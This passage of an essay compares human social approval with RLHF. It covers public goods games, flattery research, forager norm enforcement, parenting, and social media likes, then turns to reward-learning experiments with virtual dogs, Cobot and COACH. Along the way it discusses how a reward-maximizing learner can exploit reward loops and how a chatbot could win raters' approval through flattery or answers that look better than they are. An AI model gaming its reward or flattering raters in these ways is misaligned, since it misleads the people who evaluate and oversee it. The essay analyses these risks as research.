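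Nine groups played eight contribution rounds in a row, and their contributions fell steadily, as they usually do in such games. Ten groups alternated the two games, and their contributions did not fall. Players in these groups more often refused to help someone who had just kept their money. Over the eight contribution rounds, the difference between the two kinds of group was about 2.2 standard deviations. (That is a comparison of group averages, which vary less than individuals do, so it would look smaller between individuals.)

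All groups finished with four more contribution rounds. About half of them knew beforehand that no more helping rounds would follow, and their contributions dropped. The others did not know and kept contributing. This fits the formula for repeated dealings, in which people stay honest as long as they have future dealings to protect.

The pseudonyms separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of reputation. Players didn't know whose approval they were losing, but they behaved well because their record followed them from one round to the next. This suggests that in RLHF, the anonymity of raters matters less than the policy's lack of a record.

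In the last four rounds, however, players who had cooperated throughout the session cut their contributions because cooperating could no longer benefit them. Concern for their reputation had kept them cooperating, but they had not internalized the norm, at least in so short a time. Giving a policy a reputation to protect might have the same result.

### Punishment by strangers

The best evidence that approval can work without relationships or reputation comes from a contribution game with fines. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), 240 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 units per round and could invest any number of them. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 in total while the investor lost 0.6. In half the rounds, players could fine one another after seeing what everyone had invested. Each unit spent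 on a fine cost the target three.

The groups changed after every round so that no two players met twice, and nobody could look up anyone's past behavior. A player who fined a free rider, someone who let others invest, therefore could not benefit from it later. More than 80% of the students still did so at least once. About three-quarters of the fines went from people who had invested more than average to people who had invested less. In the last round with fines, 39% of players invested everything they had, while 59% invested nothing in the last round without fines.

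This is close to the situation of a policy in RLHF, which gets an immediate score from strangers and has no future dealings with them. So sanctions can work even when people are anonymous and have no relationship. Together with the Hamburg experiment, this suggests that people cooperate when selfishness leaves them worse off, whether now or later.

Lasting relationships still help people cooperate. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) compared groups that stayed together with groups they reshuffled. Fines raised contributions in both, but the groups that stayed together moved towards full cooperation, while the reshuffled ones never settled on a common level.

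Unlike a frown, a fine also takes away money. David Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players send points that expressed disapproval and cost nobody anything. At first these raised contributions about as much as fines did, but fines became more effective as the game went on. In a later version of the game, punishment sustained cooperation only when it cost the punisher little and the target a lot. RLHF may be more effective than human disapproval here, because people can ignore disapproval, while training changes the policy in response to low scores.

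Strangers can also uphold bad norms. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran a contribution game with fines in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often fined people who contributed more than they did, and the fines did little to increase cooperation. The choice of raters therefore matters even if they are anonymous.

In all of these games, players could see exactly how much everyone had contributed, so nobody could pass off 2 units as 20. A chatbot's answer is harder to assess and can win approval by looking better than it is. The success of anonymous punishment therefore shows little about how well strangers would cope with a learner that can mislead them.

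### Whether the target notices

Psychologists use the word "ingratiation" for trying to be liked in order to gain something. One form is flattery, and another is agreeing with people's opinions, which is the closest human counterpart of a sycophantic answer.

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation slightly improved people's evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and had a larger effect on how much they liked the person. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an article for people who want to earn more to give away, summarises 69 studies. Flattery had an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and agreeing with someone's opinions had an effect of 0.23. An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of flattered judges give a higher rating than the average unflattered judge, compared with 50% if flattery did nothing.

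*Political Skills which Increase Income* reports that the average effect of flattery in workplace studies was negative, as it would be if people generally saw through flattery and resented it. One reader suggested that flattery works only at first and that colleagues see through it in time, which would support the view that a lasting relationship protects the approver. The article's author replied that the difference between laboratory and workplace results disappeared once Gordon's analysis accounted for how transparent the ingratiation was. Both could be right, since colleagues may recognize insincerity more easily than strangers do. But weak performers may also flatter their bosses more, which would produce a negative correlation even if flattery helped.

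According to the same article, obvious flattery works less well but still has some effect. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass (1997) had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Players who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done still felt better about their performance, and about the computer, than players who got neutral feedback.

Roos Vonk found that people who were flattered thought better of the flatterer than people who watched somebody else being flattered did. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, draw on Vonk's experiments to explain that flattery works because people want to believe the good things they hear about themselves, so they don't look hard at the motive. Onlookers don't get the pleasure of being praised and have less reason to be lenient.

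People can partly discount agreement when they know it may be strategic. In one laboratory experiment, participants acting as managers saw workers' opinions and task performance, then decided how to divide the pay. Managers rewarded workers who agreed with them, even when the workers could change their opinions after learning the manager's, but they rewarded agreement more when the workers couldn't. When the experimenters paid managers for performance, or gave them a less noisy measure of it, the managers gave more weight to how well the workers had done. A rater paid a flat rate has no such stake in the decision unless the developer checks the ratings.

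These experiments are relevant to whether optimization can exploit the people who give approval in RLHF in ways that peers would notice. People are often poor at guarding against flattery, and being friends with the flatterer doesn't by itself protect them. But a friend can grow suspicious, while a fixed reward model can't. The negative results from workplaces suggest that this may happen, but the studies didn't follow the same pairs of people over time.

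### What onlookers do

Onlookers are much quicker to suspect flattery. In an earlier experiment by Vonk (1998), readers strongly disliked a person described as pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. Rogers and colleagues studied what onlookers think of the person being flattered. In a survey of 105 working people in Singapore, 72 had seen a colleague flatter their boss. Of these, 39% had seen the boss do the flatterer a favour, and 39% thought the boss did not realize what the compliments were for.

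Rogers and colleagues then had 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flattered a senior professor and asked for help getting a job. The professor agreed in one version and refused in the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the professor's naivety at 2.4 when the professor agreed and 1.9 when the professor refused, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

A laboratory experiment with 164 people made the scene more realistic. Participants competed for a $10 bonus by preparing a short talk. They then saw messages in which their fictitious rival told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. If the experimenter gave the tips, participants rated the experimenter 0.56 standard deviations more naive and the laboratory 0.84 standard deviations less fair. They were also less willing to take part in another study with that experimenter.

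Both experiments included flattery in every condition and varied only the response to it. Some of the drop in fairness may therefore come from the favour itself, since helping one competitor is unfair with or without a compliment. The flattery was also blatant, and the participants in the laboratory stood to lose money to the flatterer. Onlookers with nothing at stake might be less alert to flattery, and suspicious ones might mistake sincere admiration for it.

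*'I disdain the company of flatterers!'* reports that employees who notice a colleague ingratiating themselves may ostracize that colleague. According to Kim (2019), ingratiation wins over supervisors but puts off third parties.

The onlooker may still not warn the boss. Criticizing a colleague's compliments to the person who enjoyed them is awkward, and the participants in the laboratory only thought less of the experimenter. Warnings between potential victims may be easier. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2014) let players in a contribution game send notes about their former partners to those partners' next group, which could then exclude them. Contributions rose when players could both send notes and exclude people. But those players had seen exactly how much their partners gave, so they didn't have to guess who was selfish. These experiments don't show whether people pass on suspicions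 of flattery as readily, or whether the person being flattered believes them.

In RLHF, nobody can correct the reward model during a run if it rewards flattery. But raters often judge answers to other people's questions, which puts them in the position of Vonk's observers, who were harder to charm than the person receiving the compliment. This favours using raters who weren't part of the conversation, provided they see enough of it to recognize flattery.

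### When children begin to flatter

Children start to flatter before they go to school. Genyue Fu and Kang Lee (2007) asked children aged three to six to rate drawings, sometimes with the artist in the room. The youngest children gave the same rating either way. Many of the older ones gave a higher rating when the artist, adult or child, was present.

The older children also flattered people they knew more than they flattered strangers. A relationship gives people more chances to detect manipulation, but it also gives them more reason to attempt it. RLHF removes both the chances and the reason, and this experiment can't show which removal has the larger effect. Some of the children may also have been kind rather than calculating, since they had nothing obvious to gain from a stranger's goodwill.

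Five-year-olds will lie to protect their image. In *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, children divided stickers between themselves and an unknown child and kept most of them. When another child asked how many they had shared, they exaggerated.

Children seem to start spotting such behaviour later. *Being honest won’t pay* found that seven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, begin to predict that others will lie for the sake of their reputation. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of how people judge good deeds, offers an explanation. To see through a generous act, an observer has to infer a motive that conflicts with the act, which takes more thought than inferring one that matches it.

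For a couple of years, then, children may be able to deceive their peers in a way that those peers don't expect. Adults aren't very good at catching lies either. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which people with no special training or outside evidence judged whether somebody was lying, and found that they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In everyday life, people can do better by checking a story against what they already know or hear from others. A rater with two answers from an unfamiliar field often can't do this.

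## Field studies of approval in families, small communities and social media

Experimenters decide how often their participants receive praise or blame. Researchers have to watch people who live together, or collect what strangers post online, to find out how often people approve and disapprove of one another in ordinary life and what effects this has.

### Criticism in a small community

*Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) analyses notes on 308 conversations in villages of 20 to 40 people in Botswana and Namibia. Wiessner took the first notes in 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and the second set in 1996–97, when they did so much less. Wiessner recorded who praised or criticized whom, who joined in, and what happened over the following days, weeks or months.

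People criticized somebody in 171 conversations (56%) and praised somebody in 22 (7%). They praised hunting, music and healing, but praised generosity only once, although sharing food is among their most important obligations. Wiessner argues that even a "thank you" for meat would imply that sharing was more than routine, and would leave the receiver in debt. Similarly, according to *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, people who hear an act praised conclude that it is uncommon and that nobody has to do it. A parent who praises a child for telling the truth may therefore suggest that honesty is optional. A reward model can't distinguish an exceptional answer from one that merely met a basic duty, since either could get a high score.

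| What followed | After one person complained (43 cases) | After a group criticized (128 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 63% | 30% |
| Opinion rallied against the offender | 0% | 34% |
| The offender made amends or considered it | 9% | 14% |
| Others told the critic to stop | 9% | 6% |

Criticism from a group got more of a response than criticism from one person, but groups also criticized different behavior. People mostly complained alone about relatives who neglected them, while groups criticized showing off, drunkenness and troublemaking.

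Wiessner estimates that a third of the complaints with no visible response still changed what the offender did. Together with the cases where the offender visibly made amends, that makes about 44 out of 171, so criticism worked perhaps a quarter of the time. Some of the criticism may have worked later, after opinion had turned.

Even when criticism got people to share, it didn't necessarily change their values. In 1974 a respected cattle owner sat in silence through repeated accusations of arrogance and of failing to share meat. He then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away. In the 1990s, villagers repeatedly accused an ageing leader of taking more than his share, including tea and sugar that he took secretly. Whenever his standing was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal, shared it out and regained his influence. Both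 men did what the norm required, but they may have done it to restore their reputations.

Among the Ju/'hoansi, criticizing others could also affect the critic's own reputation. They attributed about 6% of the criticisms to jealousy, and others eventually told those critics to be quiet. People who criticized often and harshly became known as angry or "biting", a check that anonymous raters don't face.

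Wiessner recorded only conversations among more than three people, so the study would have missed quiet thanks between two friends. The cases also overlap, because one offence could lead to several conversations. Children were always present when groups criticized someone, so they could have learned norms by listening, but Wiessner didn't measure what they learned.

### Praise in families

Disapproval also seems to affect young children's immediate behavior more reliably than approval does. In 2012, psychologists reviewed 41 studies of children aged 1½ to 11 and found that reprimands and disapproving gestures consistently made children more compliant. Praise and friendly gestures had mixed results.

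Leijten, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, pooled 19 randomized experiments with families. Reprimands raised compliance by 0.72 standard deviations when the analysis combined observers' and parents' reports. Time-outs, in which a parent puts the child somewhere apart for a few minutes, raised observed compliance by 1.72 standard deviations. Praise did not reliably raise compliance, but the margins of error were wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

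About two-thirds of these experiments took place in laboratories, and nearly all the studies lasted a single session, so they show what gets a child to comply in the moment, such as by putting toys away. Leijten and colleagues distinguish willing compliance from compliance under pressure, but the measures they pooled don't separate the two, so a large effect of time-outs isn't evidence of internalization.

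Praise looks more effective in programmes that train parents. Across 154 trials, programmes that taught parents to use praise tended to reduce disruptive behaviour more than programmes that didn't. Praise may need weeks of repetition to work, or those programmes may have been better in other ways. No technique was associated with larger effects at later follow-ups.

In observations of ordinary play, the effect of praise depended on the situation. *Antecedents and Consequences of Child Externalizing Problems* tracked parents and children through successive short intervals. When the parent was leading the play, praise in one interval lowered the estimated chance of disobedience in the next from 10.85% to 7.57%. Praise made no detectable difference when the child was leading or when the two were tidying up. Parent and child were adjusting to each other, since disobedience also lowered the chance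 of praise in the next interval, from 5.47% to 4.27%.

Some parents rarely use praise. *The Anthropology of Childhood* draws on Robert LeVine's decades of research among Gusii villagers in Kenya. Gusii mothers rarely spoke to their infants, and later addressed their children with commands and threats rather than praise or questions. LeVine and colleagues found no evidence of widespread emotional harm. *Adapting and pre-testing the World Health Organization’s Caregiver Skills Training programme* describes a pre-test in Ethiopia of a course for caregivers of children with developmental disorders. The lead facilitator found it hard to explain why praise mattered. When caregivers described their homework, none mentioned praising their child unless staff prompted them.

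Children evidently can learn how to behave without much deliberate praise. They still meet plenty of disapproval, and they watch and listen, so these cases don't show that people can do without sanctions. But the cases weaken any analogy between RLHF and how children everywhere grow up, because praising every good act is a custom of particular places and times.

### Likes as rewards

Praise on social media is plentiful, often comes from near-strangers, and takes the form of a number without a reason. A like therefore resembles a rater's score more than anything in a Ju/'hoansi village does, and it resembles a chatbot user's thumbs-up even more closely.

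In 2021, psychologists tested whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food. They analysed more than a million posts by about 4,200 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Their model treats a post like the press of a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without the likes that another post would have earned. In simplified form, the cost of waiting a time τ before the next post is

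$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where *C* reflects the effort of posting and *R̄* is the average rate at which the person has been earning likes. The cost is lowest at τ = √(C/R̄). If *C* is 4 and *R̄* is 1, the best wait is two days. If likes come in four times as fast, it is one day. The learner in the full model doesn't solve this equation. It shortens or lengthens its waits depending on whether the last post earned more or less than expected.

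This model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. When their estimated reward rate was high, their waits between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums the reduction was between 8% and 18%. The psychologists also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19. Because the experimenters set the number of likes, this difference is good evidence that likes affect the pace of posting.

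Learning to post more often isn't the same as learning a norm, however. The analysis covered when people posted, not what they posted. A gardener who uploads more photographs of roses after a week when her posts were well received may have the same idea of a good photograph as before.

For some users, even the pace of posting no longer depends on likes. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* modelled the posting of 2,696 Twitter users as a mixture of reward learning and habit, and found more signs of habit in the most frequent posters. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation that tracked 400 Twitter users for two weeks, found that very frequent posters kept posting regardless of the response. Behaviour can therefore continue after its rewards stop even if nobody has adopted a principle, as with Heyes's Victorian children, who might go on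 standing up for adults from habit.

### Likes and moral outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. It matched the human labels 75% of the time. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about United Airlines staff forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

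The main model used the likes and shares that a person's outraged tweets received one day to predict how many outraged tweets the person posted the next. It adjusted for the previous week's outrage, responses to other tweets, follower numbers and how much the person tweeted. If the likes and shares doubled, the model predicted 2–3% more outraged tweets the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is one extra every three to five days.

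Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across a network. But they may not add up much within one person, because people who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback, as one would expect if most of the learning happens early.

Users also seem to have learned from other people's posts. Those with more politically extreme contacts expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for the users' own politics, and their outrage depended less on likes. They may not have needed likes to learn that outrage was acceptable, because they could see it in their contacts' posts. But people who enjoy outrage may also choose extreme contacts, and tweet histories can't separate the two explanations.

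News is another possible confounder. A scandal can bring an angry tweet many likes and also give its author more to be angry about the next day. The results held up when the researchers controlled for events that affected everyone on a particular day, but a dispute that only some Twitter users followed could still produce the same pattern.

Two online experiments with 120 people each removed these ambiguities. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For one group, three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other, none did. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes their choice received.

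In the first experiment, all participants received more likes for outraged tweets. On the first choice, before any feedback, the odds were about 5 to 1 in favour of outrage among people who had seen the angry feed, and 1.7 to 1 against it among those who had seen the neutral feed. Both groups chose outrage more often as they received likes. The neutral-feed group changed faster because it had more to learn.

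In the second experiment, people who had seen a neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. People can therefore learn to express either calm or anger from anonymous likes, depending on which the audience rewards.

These experiments show cause and effect, but in an artificial task. The researchers told participants to collect as many likes as they could and offered a bonus for doing so, so even a participant who disliked every angry tweet had a reason to choose them. This put participants in a position much like that of a policy trained to maximize reward, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether likes change what people think is right.

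### Upvotes and the rules of a forum

Votes on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic forums, resemble raters' judgments in one further respect: the recipient can't see who cast them. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, used 11 million posts from 100 of these forums to estimate what upvotes do to the people who receive them. (This is Charlotte Lambert, not the Nathan Lambert who wrote the RLHF Book.)

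The researchers compared users whose post scored in the top quarter for its forum with users whose post scored in the bottom half. They matched the two groups on earlier scores, posting rates, account age, wording and other features. They then compared how each group changed from the two weeks before the post to the two weeks after it. For example, if the upvoted users' average score rises from 100 to 170 while the matched users' rises from 100 to 110, the method attributes 60 points of the 70-point rise to the upvotes.

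| Later behaviour of highly upvoted authors | Estimated change | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of later posts | 57% higher | 0.14 |
| Posts per day | 2.2% more | 0.04 |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | 2.6% fewer | −0.02 |

Scores on Reddit vary so widely that the 57% amounts to only 0.14 standard deviations. Part of it may also reflect differences in talent rather than learning. Two authors with the same record over two weeks may differ in talent, and the more talented one is more likely to write the next hit. That author would go on scoring higher even without seeing the votes.

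Of these results, the fall in removals comes closest to evidence about norms, because moderators remove posts that break a forum's rules. The fall was larger among newcomers, as one would expect of people still learning the rules. But the average effect is tiny, and moderators may be more lenient towards popular authors.

After a successful post, authors' later posts were 0.3% less similar to it, a negligible difference. If upvotes simply reinforced content, the later posts should have been more similar. The measure compares whole texts, so it could miss what authors learned about tone or format. Still, these authors don't look much like a policy that has found a trick for getting high reward and repeats it.

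### How much depends on the feedback system

People can evidently learn from anonymous, counted approval. When they get a number instead of a frown and an explanation, they do more of whatever raises the number, as a model trained with RLHF does. Some of the contrast between RLHF and ordinary social life therefore comes from the feedback system and not from the learner. The company behind the system also influences what is learned. Brady and colleagues note that a platform's algorithm determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it, even if its designers never intended to encourage outrage. An AI developer has similar influence through its instructions to raters.

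The drift in the field is small, however, which may be because users differ from policies in several ways. Users have persistent accounts and therefore a record to protect, which a policy lacks. Followers remember earlier posts, and friends and employers may read them, so someone who suddenly starts posting angrily may have to explain the change at work. Users can also choose whom to follow and leave a forum whose members reward things they dislike, while a policy can't choose its raters.

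Users also get far less practice than a model trained with RLHF. The Instagram users in the 2021 analysis had posted 418 times on average, whereas OpenAI used 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage for InstructGPT. Instagram users with more followers also behaved as though each additional like was worth less to them, whereas each additional point of score counts equally under the RLHF objective.

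It is harder to judge from social media whether raters' anonymity matters. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones, although people often blame anonymity for cruelty online. One explanation is that people who condemn wrongdoing in public want others to see them do it. That is a point in favour of anonymous ratings, because anonymous raters have no audience to impress. But the commenters chose whether to give their names, and angrier people may have been more willing to do so.

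Researchers could separate the effects of the feedback system from those of the learner by varying the feedback that volunteers receive on a real platform. Some would see only a count of likes, some would see who had liked each post, and some would also get a sentence explaining why. If the volunteers who saw only the count drifted most towards crowd-pleasing, that would suggest the system was responsible.

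### Who posts, and what changes

All of these records leave out people who stopped posting. Suppose half of a forum's newcomers get no likes and give up after three posts. Approval will seem to keep the remaining members posting, but nobody will know how those who left would have responded to it. The 2021 analysis excluded anyone with fewer than ten posts. It compared each user's behavior at different times, which controls for fixed differences between people but can't make up for the missing users.

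*Individuals with depression do respond to social media likes*, a Psychiatric News report on research published in 2026, gives the same warning that the findings apply only to regular posters. The research also shows that field studies are useful because their results can differ from those in the laboratory. Laboratory studies generally link depression to weaker learning from rewards, but on Twitter people with more depressive symptoms responded more strongly to likes.

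A record of posts cannot show what the writers felt. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, and had other people judge the same messages. The judges consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. People who learn from a feed how much anger is normal may therefore conform to a higher level than the writers felt.

Whether that counts as a change in norms depends on the definition. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as a shared pattern of approval and disapproval, so by their definition a community that reliably rewards outrage has a norm of outrage even if most members are only performing. To show that members had internalized the norm, researchers would have to observe them in situations where they can't earn likes, such as an anonymous decision about whether to punish a stranger, and see whether those whose outrage had earned the most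 likes now punish more harshly than they did before.

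## Artificial learners given social reward

Researchers can examine what approval changes inside an artificial learner because they wrote its learning rule, whereas records of likes can't show what approval changed inside the people who received it. Researchers can also choose who rewards the learner and when the rewards stop. Most of these learners are very simple, such as a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles, so the experiments are better evidence of how approval can go wrong than of how often it does.

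### Rewards for walking in circles

A positive reward cycle is a series of actions that brings a learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. A pigeon exploits one when it steps back and forth because each step towards a button earns a pellet. Suppose an owner is teaching a dog to walk along a path and into a house. The owner gives 1 point of praise for each step forward, takes away half a point for each step back, and gives 1 point for going in, which ends the lesson. A dog at the door can go in and earn 1 point, but it can also step back and then forward again, which gains it half a point and leaves it still able to go in.

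With a discount factor of 0.9, one such loop followed by going in is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21, which is better than 1. Looping forever is better still:

$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.1$$

A dog that maximizes praise therefore never goes into the house. As with the pigeon, a larger penalty for stepping back closes the loophole. If the penalty is a full point, each loop is worth −0.1. The loophole also disappears if the dog cares little about the future. With the original numbers, looping beats going in only when the discount factor is above about 0.82.

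The owner's feedback makes sense as a comment on the dog's behaviour, because every step forward was correct. It fails only as a reward for the dog to maximise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to test whether people who teach with feedback mean it as comment or as reward. In the task, a dog had to walk up the left side of a three-by-three grid and along the top to a house in the corner, without entering the four garden tiles. Participants recruited online responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to treats (+1).

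| People | What they trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 24 different dogs, one step each | 36 people rewarded at least one profitable loop |
| 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 71 did |
| 37 | One dog, scripted to improve and then perform perfectly for 2 days | A six-step loop still paid 0.67 on average |
| 41 | One dog, scripted to improve and then perform perfectly for 7 days | The loop paid 0.19, which could be chance |
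| 540 | Dogs or children that really learned from the feedback | Learners that maximized reward often failed to reach the goal |

(The first and third rows are not independent of the earlier paper Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, published in 2015, which reported the same two experiments.)

The six-step loop ran along the path for three steps, through the garden for two and back to the start. Someone who gave +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one would give the loop 4 − 2 = 2 points in total. In the first experiment, participants gave it 1.20 on average. They seem to have known that a dog would like this, since 35 of the 39 judged after the training that a dog would rather have four praises and two scoldings than nothing.

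About 40% of the participants in that experiment praised any step that kept the dog on the path, including steps away from the house. A dog could therefore earn praise forever by pacing back and forth. In the 2015 analysis, only one participant gave feedback suited to a dog that maximizes reward.

With the scripted dogs, participants gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, and after seven perfect days the loop no longer reliably earned rewards. Perhaps people do think of praise as an incentive and gradually withdraw it. If so, they should cut the rewards faster when a dog starts to exploit them.

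The last three experiments, with 180 people each, tested this. Each person trained a virtual dog or a virtual four-year-old boy for ten "days" of at most ten steps each. One of six learning algorithms controlled the learner. Two treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted, and the other four treated it as reward to maximize. All six learned to stay on the path, but those that treated feedback as evidence were much more likely to go on to the goal. The reward maximizers tended to stay on the path and collect praise. Participants did not reduce their praise when this happened. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more of it to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

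All six algorithms could learn the task from a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the goal and punished steps backwards, so the task itself was not too hard for a reward maximizer. The problem was a mismatch between teacher and learner, and it was worse when the learner was more competent. Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake too.

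No one in these experiments trained a real dog or child. Real dogs and children do learn to come indoors. They may treat praise as a comment on their behavior, as the "value feedback" account of approval proposes, or they may get bored of walking in circles and want to go home, which the algorithms did not.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied how far ahead the learner looked. They analysed data from 749 people, each of whom tried to teach three dogs to walk to a door from any of four tiles in a row. Participants succeeded with about 49% of the dogs that ignored future rewards, but only 23% of those with a discount factor of 0.9. An ideal teacher could train all of them equally fast, in about 11 steps, so the gap comes from what people assume about learners.

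The same experiment complicates the conclusion that people teach best when the learner treats feedback as a comment. Two versions of that learner succeeded only 26–33% of the time. The task may explain this. Each dog started beside the door, so the teacher first had to drive it away to practise on the far tiles, and then reverse the lesson. One of the two learners added up all its feedback for an action, so after three scoldings and one praise its total was still −2. The dogs that ignored the future gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback, so one praise after the same three scoldings raised their estimate to +0.8. People may find it easiest to teach a learner that gives the most weight to the latest feedback.

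RLHF closes most of this loophole by having raters compare finished answers. A person shown one dog that walked straight in and another that circled for ten steps would choose the first. But the loophole could reopen if a developer used comparisons to score each step of a long task and then added up the scores. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so +0.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back fit raters' choices as well as +1.5 and +0.5 do. A step forward and a step back total 0 points under the first pair of scores but 2 under the second, so repeating them would keep raising the total.

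### Trainers who respond to the learner's progress

People's feedback also depends on what they have come to expect. An early sign of this came from Cobot, a program in the online chat community LambdaMOO. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let Cobot choose every few minutes among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with a command, or give weaker feedback with a playful hug or spank.

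In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, so at least nine in ten of its actions drew no response. It clearly learned what its most active trainers liked, even though its average reward fell over that time, which would normally mean that learning had failed. One of these trainers, User M, loved "roll calls", a game in which people join in if they agree with a statement, and Cobot's learned policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time. User M still gave less and less feedback. Isbell and colleagues suggest two explanations: users grow bored with a program's tricks, and satisfied users stop bothering to reward it.

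Isbell and colleagues had Cobot keep a separate model of each user's tastes and combine the models of whoever was in the room. User M supplied 19% of all the feedback, and in a single pooled model, one person's fondness for roll calls would have affected how Cobot behaved around everyone else. But with separate models, Cobot had little to learn from when a user gave little feedback. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most users Cobot ended up choosing almost at random. Pooling raters' judgments, as RLHF does, lets a model learn something from people who give only a few.

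Boredom and satisfaction both reduce how much feedback people give, and expectations can change whether that feedback is positive or negative. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people can reward or punish the same behavior depending on what they have seen before. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the area, others a mediocre dog that took a needlessly long route, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long route. On a scale from −50 to +50, the dog's first step in that round earned an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre one and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

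MacGlashan and colleagues model this with what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *Q* is the reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual, and *V* is the reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. If the best route is worth 10, the long way round 6 and the forbidden route 0, the long way round has an advantage of +6 for the bad dog and −4 for the good one.

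The mediocre dog's advantage is zero because it is doing what it always does. But participants punished it at least as hard as they punished the good dog for getting worse, so they were not responding only to improvement. They may also have been comparing the dog with the behaviour they wanted, or losing patience after two rounds of the same mistake.

A learner that ignores this habit can unlearn a behaviour because someone praised it. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot running TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as a sample of a fixed reward. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once more for that, and it drove off. Suppose the robot had estimated staying at 10 points and moving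 at 4. The trainer gives one point of praise to confirm that staying is still right, but because one is far below 10, the robot could lower its estimate for staying to 3, which makes moving the higher-valued action.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed an alternative called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise strengthens the action. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can also settle on poor behaviour, even when the feedback really is the advantage, and proved that a modified version avoids this (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

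Comparisons protect RLHF from much of this problem as well. A rater used to excellent answers may be harder to please but still has to pick the better of two, and a change in standards that affects both answers equally cancels out. A user's thumbs-up lacks this protection because it rates one answer on its own. In a chatbot's first month, users who expect little from it may reward an answer that they would mark down a year later, so a developer who combines ratings from both periods is mixing two standards.

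A fixed reward model and a human trainer can also have similar effects once a behavior is learned. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, subtract the expected score from the score an answer received. Once polite answers are routine, another one hardly changes the policy, much as if a satisfied owner had stopped handing out treats. But the reward model's standard stays the same. A human trainer who sees the dog pacing up and down can decide that pacing no longer deserves praise, although Ho and colleagues' participants mostly didn't.

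### A caregiver who leaves

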